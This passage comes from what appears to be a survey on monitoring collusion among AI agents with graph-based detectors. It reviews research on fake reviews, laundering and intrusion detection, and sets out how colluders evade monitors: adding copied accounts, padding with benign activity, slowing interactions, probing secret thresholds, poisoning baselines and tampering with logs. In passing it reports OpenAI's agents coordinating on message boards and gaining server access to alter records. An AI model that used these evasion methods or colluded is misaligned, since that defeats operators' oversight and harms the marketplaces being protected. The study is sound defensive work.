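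The spammers may not have been hiding from a graph detector. They wanted potential customers to see their advertisements, so they had little reason to link to other fake accounts. A detector can therefore miss people who don't know it exists if their scheme doesn't need the structure it looks for. However, the sample includes only accounts that Renren caught, and about 100,000 of them came from a new detector that treated having friends who weren't connected to each other as suspicious. That detector could have missed tightly linked fakes, but Renren had found the other 560,000 with earlier methods.

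The graph was still useful, because the fakes' friends rarely knew each other. An account's clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its friends who are friends with each other, averaged 0.0386 for real users and 0.0006 for fakes. The new detector combined this with how often an account sent friend requests and the share of those requests that people accepted (26% for fakes and 79% for real users). Simple thresholds on these three signals caught 98.7% of 1,000 fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 real accounts. At that rate, a single pass over all 120 million users would flag 600,000 real people, almost as many as the total number of fakes in the study.

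### A score that camouflage cannot lower

Sellers of fake reviews and followers have less freedom than spammers, because their customers pay for links. If a restaurant buys 30 reviews, 30 accounts must link to it, and a seller who reuses accounts for many customers creates a dense block of links. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) builds a detector around this constraint. Its graph has two kinds of nodes, accounts and objects, and an edge means an account reviewed or followed an object.

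In the simplest version, a group's score is its density, or edges per node. Suppose 30 accounts all review the same 20 products. That makes 600 edges among 50 nodes, a density of 12. If each account then reviews 100 other products to look normal, that adds 3,000 edges, but they all lead to products outside the group, so its density is still 12.

Very popular products attract many reviews without any fraud, so FRAUDAR gives their edges less weight. If we leave out optional scores for individual nodes, the weighted density of a group $S$ is

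$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\substack{(i,j) \in E \\ i,j \in S}} \frac{1}{\log(d_j + 5)}$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $i$ is an account, $j$ is an object and $d_j$ is the object's total number of edges. A review of a product with 10,000 reviews counts about 39% as much as a review of a product with 30.

The defence requires each review's weight to depend on the product's popularity, not the account's activity. If the weight fell as an account posted more reviews, a ring member with 20 reviews could add 980 elsewhere and cut the weight of each original review by more than half. Under FRAUDAR's rule, reviews of outside products don't change the score because they don't affect the popularity of the ring's products.

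The proof covers only edges from the ring's accounts to outside objects. Honest reviews of the ring's own products do reduce the weights, so a ring that promotes already popular products starts with a lower score. Hooi and colleagues tested a related case by adding honest edges to the fraudulent products at half the density of the ring's own edges, and the results hardly changed.

FRAUDAR searches with the peeling algorithm from the first section, adapted to these weights. In tests on Amazon reviews, the researchers planted a ring of 200 accounts and 200 products among 2,000 of each. Once each ring account reviewed about eight of the ring's 200 products, FRAUDAR's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 both without camouflage and with each of three kinds of it. One kind used hijacked accounts, whose earlier honest reviews served as camouflage.

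On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible links present. The researchers hand-labelled a sample without knowing which accounts came from the block. They labelled 57% of the sampled followers from the block as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% in a control group with similar follower counts and 12% in a random one. This is good evidence that the block contained organised fraud, but deletion and suspension are imperfect signs of fraud.

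### How much a ring can still do

FRAUDAR limits what a ring can do, even though it doesn't find every ring. In the earlier example of 30 accounts and 20 products, suppose the densest honest group in the graph has an unweighted density of 3. The ring then has to cut its edges to 150 to blend in. Each account can write only 5 of its 20 reviews, and each product gets an average of 7.5 fake reviews instead of 30.

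That figure assumes the search always finds the densest group. Peeling guarantees only a group at least half as dense as the densest one. If it returns a group with density $\hat{g}$, then a ring with $m$ accounts and $n$ objects can have at most

$$2\hat{g}\,(m+n)$$

edges. With $\hat{g} = 3$, the proven limit is 300 edges, or 10 reviews per account. In practice peeling may do better than its guarantee, so the ring would be taking a risk anywhere between 150 and 300.

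How strict this limit is depends on the honest traffic. On a sparse TripAdvisor dataset, Hooi and colleagues calculate that a ring of 50 accounts promoting 100 to 1,000 businesses must create fewer than 2% of the possible links, which is less than one fake review per business. But if a company's 100 AI agents all use the same 100 internal tools, they form an honest group with 10,000 edges and 200 nodes. That group has a density of 50, so the ring with a density of 12 no longer stands out.

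A larger ring can also hide a smaller one. The Twitter block has an unweighted density of about 1,400, so the guarantee rules out only groups denser than about 2,800 until the operator removes the block and searches again.

The more serious weakness is that the limit grows with the number of accounts. The original ring delivered 600 reviews with 30 accounts. With 180 accounts, there would be 200 nodes, so the same 600 reviews would give a density of 3, and each account would write only three or four. If no account writes more than three, the density stays below 3 however many accounts join. The ring can therefore avoid detection by buying 150 more accounts, so the protection adds roughly the price of those accounts to the ring's costs.

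Some schemes don't need a dense block. For example, the 337 x402 wallets that all paid one address had a density just under 1, if repeated payments count as one edge.

### Gangs that add nodes to fool a GNN

GNN detectors have no such protection against camouflage. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) simulated gangs that try to make their members look honest to such a detector. The attacker knows the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so it trains a substitute model and plans the attack against that. After the detector has finished training, the attacker can add new nodes with chosen features and links, but it cannot alter existing nodes or edges.

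In the main tests, the gang can add at most 5% or 20% as many nodes as it has members and direct neighbours, depending on the dataset, but it can always add at least one. At the 5% rate, a gang with 400 members and neighbours in total could add up to 20 nodes. A second limit, on new edges, depends on how many edges the gang's members usually have.

The three datasets cover news articles, restaurant and hotel reviews, and insurance claims from an unnamed company. The table gives the share of fraudulent nodes that each detector missed before and after the attack, when the attacker used a standard GNN as the substitute. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA are GNNs designed to detect fraud.

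| Dataset | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |
| Reviews | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| Insurance claims | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The damage ranged from almost total to slight. GAGA, which combines neighbours in groups, was the least affected on news and reviews but the most affected on insurance claims. The attack also didn't depend much on choosing the links well. On news articles, CARE-GNN still missed 79.6% of the fraud when the attacker chose the new nodes' features carefully but linked them at random.

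A gang has an advantage over separate fraudsters because its members can share the nodes they add. If ten fraudsters each add one honest-looking node and link only to their own, each gains one honest-looking neighbour. If they all link to every new node, each gains ten. This takes 100 edges instead of 10, which matters little where edges are easy to create.

Choi and colleagues found that larger gangs gain more. On news articles, the share that CARE-GNN missed rose from 48% to 59% for the smallest gangs and from 55% to 99% for the largest. However, the larger gangs generally had larger budgets too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of coordination. The researchers also assembled the gangs from fraudulent nodes with shared metadata or links, and these gangs aren't known to have conspired.

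Real fraudsters may be harder to spot than those in the standard datasets, even before an attack, so good results on those datasets may overstate how well a detector works in practice. *Grad* (2025) reports that the features of fraudsters who used heavy camouflage in practice were 83.2% similar to those of ordinary users, compared with 41.8% in a widely used Amazon dataset.

### Paid reviewers are in short supply

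The best evidence that graph position is hard to fake comes from Amazon. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) had unusually good ground truth because they watched sellers arrange the fraud in private Facebook groups of about 16,000 members each. The sellers recruited reviewers there and refunded the product's price after a five-star review. Research assistants collected about 1,500 products from these groups, and the researchers compared them with 2,714 competing products.

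The researchers linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. Ordinary products have millions of potential customers, so they seldom share many reviewers. Products with bought reviews rely on the much smaller pool of people willing to write them, so they tend to share reviewers and form clusters. A seller can ask for better wording or different photographs, but it cannot easily find paid reviewers who haven't also worked for other sellers.

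The results support this, though by less than the argument might suggest:

| Evidence used | AUROC | Buyers caught | Honest products flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All combined | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Network features caught the most review buyers but flagged more than twice as many honest products as text features did. If 5% of products bought reviews, only about one in five of the network model's alarms would be correct. Combining the graph with other evidence works better than using the graph alone.

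The claim about cost is an economic argument; he and his colleagues did not observe sellers trying to escape a network detector. They also applied their method to 65,000 products without ground truth and found that two clusters, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. But their own classifier had identified the suspects partly from the same network features, so this concentration is not independent confirmation.

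Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) provide somewhat better support in a later study, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*. Using only public data, they recovered 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that also appeared in Facebook recruitment groups. In Amazon data from 2023, about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchasers belonged to a structure that looked like coordinated recruitment. Recruiters had apparently not abandoned this pattern, but we don't know whether they were trying to, and the estimate would miss any who hid it.

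Fraud made products on Amazon cluster unusually tightly, whereas the friends of fake accounts on Renren clustered unusually loosely. The direction depends on whether the scheme has to reuse something scarce. Paid reviewers on Amazon were scarce, so the same reviewers linked several products in the graph. Renren's spammers could approach new strangers with every account. A monitor that treats high clustering as suspicious everywhere would have ranked Renren's fake accounts as less suspicious than its real users.

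### The price of each kind of link

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, consider how easily an attacker can change the links in a fraud graph. These graphs often combine several kinds of link, such as a shared account, a shared product and a shared device. Each kind may help detect fraud in past data, but an attacker will change whichever is easiest to change. They say a detector is in a "trust trap" if it beats a graph-free version of itself on normal data but does no better than that version, or does worse, under attack.

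On Yelp reviews, a detector that used neighbours' features had an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.935 for the same type of model without the graph. When links through a shared user account were easy to manipulate, an attack lowered the first detector's AUROC to 0.442, which is worse than guessing. When those links were hard to manipulate, it fell only to 0.924, even with ten times the attack budget. Across six datasets, graph detectors trained on normal data fell below their graph-free versions in 58 of 90 settings. For most of the detectors, these results come from the best attacks the researchers could find, so the true worst-case scores may be lower.

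Agents with few links are the easiest to disguise. If an agent with nine neighbours of a certain kind adds another, the new one contributes a tenth of the average, but if the agent had none, the new one determines the whole average. In a dataset of Chinese companies, between 70% and 91% of the fraudulent firms had no neighbours of a given kind, and some detectors' AUROC fell almost to zero under attack. One remedy is to ignore a type of link until an agent has a minimum number of them, such as five, so an agent with none must add five before they affect its score. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove that this helps when the link is informative, many agents lack it and the attacker cannot add enough links to reach the minimum. On real data, 2 of the 17 kinds of link they tested met these conditions.

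Colluders can also avoid links to their accomplices. In a synthetic example with three kinds of link, the easiest successful attack mostly cut identity links between fraudsters. Replacing an AI agent with a fresh copy would have much the same effect.

An operator could try to make links harder to fake, but the benefit depends on which kind of link it protects. In tests with simple linear detectors, making one kind of link impossible to manipulate left a successful attack no harder 85% of the time, because the attacker's easiest plan didn't depend on that kind. A marketplace that verifies devices would gain little if colluders could disguise themselves more easily with small payments.

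The prices in this study are hypothetical, and the attackers have full knowledge of the detector. The researchers' own selection method led them to ignore the graph in 82% of cases on real data, and they conclude that ignoring it is the safe choice when costs are unknown. That seems too cautious for an operator that can measure costs or use the graph only to decide whom to investigate. But it is a reasonable warning against trusting a graph detector because it performed well on past fraud.

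### Payments that pass through many banks

Each bank sees only its own part of the transaction graph, so money launderers move money through accounts at several banks to keep any one bank from following the whole route. The operator of a payment system can see the transfers between all of those banks.

*Project Hertha*, a 2025 study, measured how much that wider view adds. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, ran it with the Bank of England. The study simulated 308 million payments among 1.8 million accounts and inserted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Each monitor could flag 1% of accounts, roughly the share that were illicit.

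The payment system alone found 39% of the illicit accounts, fewer than the 44% that banks found by examining their own customers. Banks that also received the payment system's findings caught 12% more than they did alone, or about 49% of the illicit accounts. A monitor could flag only about as many accounts as were illicit, so these percentages are also roughly the share of alarms that were correct. That share is far higher than the 9% in the first section's example, but more than half of the illicit accounts still went undetected.

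The wider view helped most with complicated schemes spread over many banks. It also improved detection by 26% for three types of scheme left out of the training data. This suggests that a network-wide monitor can recognise some unfamiliar schemes, but the simulated launderers didn't choose those schemes to evade the monitor. Models trained without confirmed past cases were far less effective, which is discouraging for platforms where nobody yet has confirmed cases of colluding agents.

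*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) does let launderers adapt. Its simulated attacker knows the detector completely but can only redirect its own illicit payments to different criminal accounts, not add payments or change their amounts or times. The paper measures the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, reflects how rare illicit payments are. Rerouting up to 5% of the illicit payments reduced this area by less than 5%, while rerouting half reduced it by as much as a fifth. Random rerouting reduced it much less.

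This attack is weaker than the one by fraud gangs, probably in part because the launderers couldn't surround themselves with honest-looking accounts. The researchers also repaired most of the damage by training the detector on attacked examples. Its performance under attack then fell only about as much as the original detector's did under random rerouting, and its performance on normal data changed little. However, they tested the repaired detector only against the type of attack used in training, so another type might be more effective.

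In a separate test on artificial graphs, the attack could keep the number of two-way and three-way payment loops nearly constant and remain almost as effective. An operator checking those totals for tampering would probably have seen nothing unusual.

Real launderers may adapt less than simulated ones. Banks review transactions above secret thresholds, and a launderer who knew a threshold could split large payments to stay below it. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025) looked for such splitting at a major Danish bank by comparing the distribution of transactions with the smooth one they would expect without it. They found no sign of splitting, although in simulations their method could detect it when it affected as little as 0.1% to 0.5% of transactions. The result covers one bank and one tactic, but it suggests that keeping thresholds secret can be effective against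 human launderers.

### When accounts, time and coordination are cheap

None of these studies involves AI agents, so we can only infer how far their results apply. The logic of density scores and the vulnerability of GNNs to honest-looking neighbours should both carry over directly.

The largest difference between fraud rings and colluding AI agents is how easily they can add accounts. The ring that needed 150 more accounts to escape FRAUDAR would have to recruit people, hijack accounts or build convincing profiles, while an owner of AI agents could copy one agent 150 times. The argument from Amazon is also weaker for AI agents, because reviewers aren't scarce if an owner can add more on demand.

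Merging agents with the same owner would restore some of the protection, but only if the graph keeps repeated edges. Suppose one owner runs all 180 accounts that review the 20 products. Merging them leaves 600 reviews among 21 nodes, a density of about 29. If the operator counts each owner-product pair once, only 20 edges remain, and the density falls below 1. Merging does not help against rings whose members have different owners.

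Agents can also act more slowly than paid reviewers, who want their refunds soon. If each agent spread its share of the 600 reviews over a year, a monitor that built a new graph every month would find about 50 edges among the original 50 nodes, a density of 1. A single graph for the whole year would restore the density of 12, but it would also include a year of honest coincidences.

Easy coordination removes another source of evidence. Fake-review sellers had to advertise to recruit strangers, which let researchers watch them and obtain ground truth. One owner with 180 agents doesn't have to advertise. Agents with different owners still have to find each other, as OpenAI's agents did on their message boards, and an operator may learn more by watching such meeting places than by refining its score.

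Secret thresholds are probably also less secure here than in banking, because an owner can test them with disposable agents, while launderers risk an investigation each time they test a bank's limits. Delaying the response, or sometimes varying it, would make these tests less informative.

Some edges may remain hard to fake, especially those that need an independent party's agreement. Fake accounts on Renren could send unlimited friend requests, but real people rejected about three-quarters of these requests. Many software services will deal with any agent that pays, so a sale is much weaker evidence of trust than an accepted friend request. An operator could give more weight to long contracts, or to deposits that another company stands to lose.

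It could also charge for new accounts. Like fees on x402 payments, this would mainly deter low-value schemes. A non-refundable fee of $20 per agent would cost the ring $3,000 for its 150 extra accounts, but it would also cost an honest company with 1,000 agents $20,000.

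## Intruders who imitate normal computer activity

Paid reviewers are scarce, but an intruder who controls a computer can start any number of programs on it, much as an owner can copy an AI agent. Security researchers have therefore studied whether an intruder can hide from a graph monitor just by adding normal activity.

### The graph inside a computer

A provenance graph records what the programs on a computer did. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each edge is a timestamped event, such as a process reading a file. It resembles the agent-and-object graph suggested for OpenAI's package server, with processes in place of agents.

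In an intrusion staged for DARPA, the US military's research agency, the attacker exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser. Firefox wrote a malicious program to disk. The program ran with administrator rights, contacted the attacker's server and fetched a second program. Each step added an edge to the graph, so a path leads from the browser to the server. But only 3,119 of the 32.4 million recorded events, about one in 10,000, belonged to the attack.

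Most of these detectors learn from normal activity alone, since nobody has examples of future intrusions. Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *KAIROS*, present a detector that scores every new edge. KAIROS keeps a list of numbers for each node that summarises its history. When an event occurs, a temporal graph model uses the histories of the two nodes and some of their neighbours to predict which of nine types of event it will be. The score is the prediction error:

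$$\text{error}(e) = -\log P(\text{actual type of } e \mid \text{history before } e)$$

The error is about 0.1 if the model gave the actual type a probability of 90%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. KAIROS then updates both histories, so a thousand connections in one minute can look different from a thousand spread over a day.

KAIROS divides time into 15-minute windows and looks for nodes that are rare in normal activity and have an edge whose error is far above the window's average. It links windows that share such a node and multiplies their scores, so three linked windows that score 3 each reach 27, while an isolated window that scores 10 stays at 10. A single strange edge does not raise an alarm, and slow intrusions, whose steps are connected, tend to score higher than harmless oddities, which usually are not connected.

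In Cheng and colleagues' tests on eight datasets, KAIROS flagged every time window that contained an attack. Depending on the dataset, between 44% and 100% of the windows it flagged did contain one. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that KAIROS caught only 8 of 17 attack campaigns in a later, harder test. To catch a campaign, a detector had to flag at least one process, file or connection that took part in the attack, rather than just the 15-minute window in which it happened.

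### Five detectors, all evaded

In a mimicry attack, an intruder makes malicious activity resemble normal activity. Wagner and Soto demonstrated such attacks in 2002 against detectors that read sequences of operations. In *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tested whether detectors that use provenance graphs are also vulnerable.

The attacks targeted five detectors: StreamSpot, Unicorn, ProvDetector, Pagoda and an autoencoder (a model that learns to compress and reconstruct normal graphs). The intruder could add activity but not remove any, could act only through processes already under their control, and could not alter the logs. The intrusion still had to work. In most tests the intruder could read the system's logs, so they knew what normal activity looked like. Across more than 100 recorded attacks, adding benign-looking structure to the graphs evaded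 every detector every time.

These detectors are vulnerable because they judge a summary of a large graph. Suppose a detector divides the graph into small pieces and records how common each kind is. If 200 of an intrusion's 1,000 pieces are unusual, they make up 20% of the summary. If the intruder adds 19,000 ordinary pieces, the same 200 make up only 1%. The full graph still links all the extra activity to the compromised program that started it, but the summary loses that link because each piece covers only a few steps.

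Evading StreamSpot on one dataset took at least 250,000 edges of padding, while the attacks themselves averaged 28,000. But a normal browsing session had about 295,000 edges, so a monitor that only counted events would not have flagged the padded attacks. On the DARPA data, 80,000 extra edges, less than 2% of the normal activity, were enough to evade StreamSpot or Unicorn.

Evading ProvDetector took only about 10,000 extra edges because the detector judges a graph by its 20 most unusual paths. Goyal and colleagues predict that this number would stay the same even for a graph covering months of activity. Reviewing only the 20 strangest agent conversations each day would have a similar weakness.

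An attack designed for one detector often failed against another, but Goyal and colleagues found a combination that evaded three detectors at once. They also tried a live intrusion in which the intruder knew that Firefox was running but not which websites the victim had visited. None of the three detectors raised an alarm, although ProvDetector ranked some of the added activity among its most unusual paths.

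The results depended heavily on the choice of attack. Goyal and colleagues also ran a general-purpose method that learns by trial and error how to fool graph classifiers. After seven days it had not evaded StreamSpot once, while their own attack generated an attempt in less than two seconds. A developer who had tried only the general method would have concluded that StreamSpot was robust.

### Replayed or redesigned attacks

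Goyal and colleagues suggested that detectors that judge individual nodes or edges might resist their attack. If Firefox writes a strange program to disk, that event is still strange even when thousands of ordinary events happen elsewhere.

Later tests seemed to confirm this. Yang and colleagues report that Bilot and colleagues tried this kind of attack on seven newer detectors, including KAIROS, in a 2025 benchmark, and that it left those that judge nodes or edges largely unaffected. Yang and colleagues then ran Goyal and colleagues' published code against their own detector, ProvFusion. The attack hid none of the malicious nodes that ProvFusion had previously caught. It also caused slightly more false alarms, probably because some of the added edges looked odd where they were attached.

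Cheng and colleagues tested KAIROS on a published dataset containing a disguised attack. KAIROS detected the attack but reported only a small part of it. The researchers first suspected that the disguise had partly worked, then found that the dataset left out much of the original attack. The test therefore provides little evidence about how much a disguise could hide from KAIROS.

All of these tests reused an attack designed for whole-graph detectors. They show that an intruder using that attack would probably fail, but not what an intruder who studied the new detector could do. In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban redesigned the attack for four node-level detectors and reduced their recall by 59% on average, and to zero in the worst case. All four were among the seven detectors in Bilot and colleagues' benchmark.

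| Test | Detectors | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Five older detectors | Designed for them | All evaded |
| Bilot and colleagues | Seven newer detectors | Older type reused | Node and edge detectors largely unaffected |
| Cheng and colleagues | KAIROS | Published data reused | Attack detected, but the data were incomplete |
| Yang and colleagues | ProvFusion | Published code reused | No loss of detection, slightly more false alarms |
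| Nasr and colleagues | Four node detectors | Redesigned | Recall down 59% on average |

Nasr and colleagues did not test KAIROS or other detectors that score edges, so those may still be harder to evade. Cheng and colleagues argue that an intruder would have to imitate both the structure and the order of normal events, and would probably need to know how the trained model works. They also cite earlier evidence that existing attacks on graph models fail against provenance detectors. Like the seven-day test on StreamSpot, that evidence is limited because a new attack could succeed where existing ones failed.

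Newer detectors are designed to account for mimicry. *MirGuard* (2025) aims to resist attackers who manipulate the graph. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an intruder may imitate normal behaviour, and compares each program with others of the same identity. For example, a web server normally handles network connections, while a file viewer mostly reads files. An intruder would then have to choose activity that is normal for that program, not just common on the computer. Stable results under mimicry would be strong evidence for either design only if the attacker had adapted to that design.

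Comparing agents by identity could help on a platform where each agent has a narrow job. A translation agent that started negotiating prices would stand out. The comparison would help much less with general-purpose assistants, which may translate and negotiate on the same day.

### Diluted groups and ordinary steps

A monitor for AI agents could score a whole group's activity or each interaction separately. The intrusion studies suggest that colluders could dilute a group score by sending harmless messages, which takes little effort. Scores for single interactions are harder to dilute but can miss collusion in which each step is ordinary.

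Suppose three companies' sales agents secretly take turns winning a buyer's monthly contract. Each month all three send quotes, two of them slightly too high to win, and the buyer's agent accepts the third. Every quote and payment looks normal, so a model like the one in KAIROS would give each edge a low error. With no suspicious node to connect the months, the monitor would also miss the evidence of collusion, which is the order of the winners over a year.

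In the Firefox intrusion, KAIROS similarly missed the browser's connections to the attacker's addresses because browsers contact unfamiliar addresses all the time. It still caught the intrusion because later steps were unusual, but the three sales agents might never need to take an unusual step.

Goyal and colleagues expect that an intruder could evade some detectors by dividing the work among cooperating processes, but they did not test this. These detectors follow one path through the graph at a time, so they cannot represent suspicious activity that spreads over several branches. This attack is a closer parallel to collusion. One intruder would control all of the processes, whereas colluding agents may have different owners, but the difficulty for the monitor is much the same.

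A monitor can score a group on one specific pattern instead of averaging everything its members do. In the example, it could record only who won each contract and test whether the winners alternate more regularly than they would by chance. The agents could exchange any number of harmless messages without changing the result. FRAUDAR's density score resists camouflage for a similar reason. However, the operator has to know which pattern to look for, whereas an anomaly detector can sometimes catch a scheme that nobody has described.

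KAIROS is a compromise between the two approaches. It starts with single edges and builds groups only from suspicious ones, so it leaves ordinary windows out of the calculation. It can still miss an attack among other activity, because the cutoff for a suspicious edge depends on all the errors in the same window. When Cheng and colleagues lengthened the windows from 15 minutes to an hour, KAIROS missed more attacks.

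Detectors can also combine several kinds of score. Yang and colleagues compared a detector that judges nodes with one that judges edges and found that almost no malicious nodes got high scores from both. ProvFusion therefore scores each node's attributes, its position in the graph and its interactions. It runs seven tests on these scores and flags the node if at least four are positive. It caught 16 of the 17 campaigns, twice as many as KAIROS.

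Voting can reintroduce some of the dilution, though. In the campaign that ProvFusion missed, one node's position was more unusual than that of 99% of normal nodes, but its attributes and interactions looked ordinary. Another node scored highly on all three but fell just short of the threshold. A lower threshold might have caught the campaign, but with more false alarms.

Detecting a campaign is also much easier than finding every malicious node in it. On the six datasets with detailed results, ProvFusion detected 13 of 14 campaigns but flagged only 149 of the 491 malicious nodes. Flagging some of the nodes may be enough to start an investigation on one computer, where an analyst can follow the edges from a flagged file. But an operator who excluded only the flagged agents from a marketplace could leave most of a colluding ring in place.

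All these detectors need a baseline of normal activity, which is harder to establish for agents. Cheng and colleagues assume that no intruder is present while KAIROS is trained, but a busy agent platform may never have a period that is known to be free of collusion. New software can also trigger false alarms, as an unfamiliar screenshot program did in one test. Retraining on those false alarms removed the two that had occurred on a later day. But retraining on dismissed alarms could let colluders poison the detector if a reviewer dismisses real collusion by mistake.

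### Missing and false records

The intruders in these studies could not alter the logs. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) reviewed 38 papers on this generation of detectors and found that 28 either assume the records are trustworthy or exclude tampering. None of the 38 explains which of its conclusions would still hold if someone had deleted, delayed or forged records. This matters for AI agents because OpenAI's agents gained enough access to a server to change what it stored.

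Records can also disappear without an attack, for instance when a logging system runs out of capacity. Heinzl and Nissl stress that a missing record does not show that nothing happened. In their example, an intruder steals a password on one computer and uses it to log in to another. If the login record is missing, a detector cannot confirm the login, but should not rule it out. A monitor for agents should likewise report a period with gaps in its log as undetermined, not as free of collusion.

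A missing edge hardly changes a score averaged over thousands of interactions, but a monitor that scores single edges loses all its evidence if that edge was the only unusual step in a plot. In the reviewed papers, one detector still flagged an attack when relevant events were missing from the log, while the developers of another noted that losing one or two events could change its verdict.

Even records that no one has tampered with can show events in the wrong order when they come from different computers. A 2007 study cited by Heinzl and Nissl found that about a quarter of some 8,000 web servers had clocks that were wrong by more than ten seconds. For example, one platform might log that agent A posted a file at 12:00:05, and another that agent B acted on its contents at 12:00:08. If each clock could be wrong by up to ten seconds, B may have acted first, and the timestamps alone would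 establish the order only if they were more than 20 seconds apart. The rule that linked OpenAI's agents through writes and later reads avoids this problem when both events are on one server, but not when agents communicate across several companies' systems. None of the detectors in the review has a stated limit on clock error.

Forged records are harder to deal with than missing ones because they can be consistent with each other. Someone who controls a log could remove a colluder's edges or add edges that make an honest agent look guilty. Tamper-evident logging can reveal changes to stored entries, but it cannot show that an entry was true when it was stored. Comparing the logs of two platforms would be a better check, provided the colluders do not control both.

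## Attacks on models of time-stamped graphs

Colluders can mislead a monitor that learns from interaction records without forging any, because their genuine interactions also shape what it treats as normal. This matters most for models that update themselves after every event. Researchers have attacked these and other models of changing graphs since at least 2019, but mostly to spoil predictions of who will interact next, so any implications for detecting collusion are inferred.

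### A memory for every node

Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, introduced a widely used design, the temporal graph network (TGN). A TGN stores a list of numbers, called a memory, for each node. A new node's memory starts as all zeros. When nodes $i$ and $j$ interact at time $t$, the model collects the details in a message $\mathbf{m}_i$ and uses it to update the memory $\mathbf{s}_i$:

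$$\mathbf{m}_i(t) = \big[\mathbf{s}_i(t^-),\ \mathbf{s}_j(t^-),\ \Delta t,\ \mathbf{e}_{ij}(t)\big], \qquad \mathbf{s}_i(t) = \text{mem}\big(\mathbf{m}_i(t),\ \mathbf{s}_i(t^-)\big)$$

Here $t^-$ is the time just before the event, $\Delta t$ is the time since the node's last event, and $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$ holds features such as the size of a payment. The function mem is a small neural network. The model updates the memory of $j$ in the same way. The function stays fixed after training, but the memories keep changing with every event.

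To predict whether two nodes will interact, the model combines each node's memory with the memories of its recent neighbours. A second network turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. During training, the model learns to give high scores to interactions that happened and low scores to random pairs of nodes.

An operator can turn this into a monitor by flagging any interaction that scored below a threshold just before it happened. Suppose an agent pays the same three suppliers every week. Another payment to one of them might score 0.95, and a first payment to an unknown account 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second payment would raise an alarm. KAIROS, from the previous section, works similarly. TGNs are still in use. For example, *FINESSE* (2026), a simulator of financial transactions, includes one as a baseline for detecting fraud.

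Such a monitor measures how familiar an interaction is, not whether the operator allows it. Two colluding agents that deal with each other every day will soon get high scores. A new Sybil account has an empty memory, so its behaviour cannot contradict its history. The memories can also lag behind fast activity, because Rossi and colleagues process events in batches of 200 and score a whole batch before adding any of it to the memories. If 100 payments between two colluders fell within one batch, the model would score the last payment before adding the first to the memories.

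### Adding edges before training

T-SPEAR is the starting point for poisoning these models. *Spear and Shield* (Lee, Lee and Shin, 2023) tests the attack on TGN and three other models. The attacker does not know the target model's design or weights, but sees the whole dataset, including the later periods used for testing. The attacker trains its own TGN as a stand-in and adds edges that the stand-in scores as unlikely. Four limits keep the added edges inconspicuous: a cap on their total number, timing that follows real traffic, a restriction to recently active nodes, and a cap on additions per node.

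The four datasets cover activity on Wikipedia, students' use of online courses (MOOC), messages in an online community (UCI) and trust ratings among Bitcoin traders. For each real interaction, the model ranks the true partner against 100 random alternatives. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the true partner's position, so a model that always ranks the true partner first scores 100% and one that guesses scores about 5%.

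When allowed to add up to 30% as many edges as the original graph had, T-SPEAR lowered MRR by an average of 18.9%. On the Wikipedia dataset, TGN's MRR fell from 80.5% to 60.0%. But adding edges at random lowered MRR by an average of 14.7%, so most of the damage came from the number of added edges, not from how T-SPEAR chose them.

With a 30% budget, the added edges make up 23% of the resulting graph. One party can reach such a share where interactions cost almost nothing. For example, the 337 wallets of the x402 operator lnpay made about 23% of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted. However, those wallets all paid one address, while T-SPEAR spreads its edges across the graph.

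Lee and colleagues also built a defence, T-SHIELD. During training, it discards edges with low scores, using a threshold that rises as the model improves, and discourages sudden changes in each node's representation. Under T-SPEAR, it raised TGN's MRR by an average of 11.2% across three datasets and three attack budgets. At the largest budget, it raised MRR from 60.0% to 76.1% on Wikipedia, but only from 48.2% to 53.9% on MOOC, where MRR was 61.8% before the attack.

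T-SHIELD's filter works much like the monitor described above, so its accuracy is more relevant to collusion than MRR is. The filter separated added edges from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.86 on Wikipedia, 0.67 on MOOC and 0.62 on UCI. These results probably overstate how well it would detect collusion, because T-SPEAR deliberately adds unlikely edges, which the filter is designed to catch. Colluders trying to avoid an alarm would prefer interactions that look likely.

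### Replacing edges between other parties

*LORETTA* (Pal, Bachina and colleagues, 2025) assumes a less informed attacker, who sees only the training period and knows nothing about the model. Its attack, LoReTTA, needs no stand-in model, which makes it up to ten times faster than T-SPEAR. It removes edges that score as influential on simple measures and replaces them with edges between nodes that have never interacted. It follows the same limits on budget, timing and recent activity, and keeps each node's number of edges roughly unchanged.

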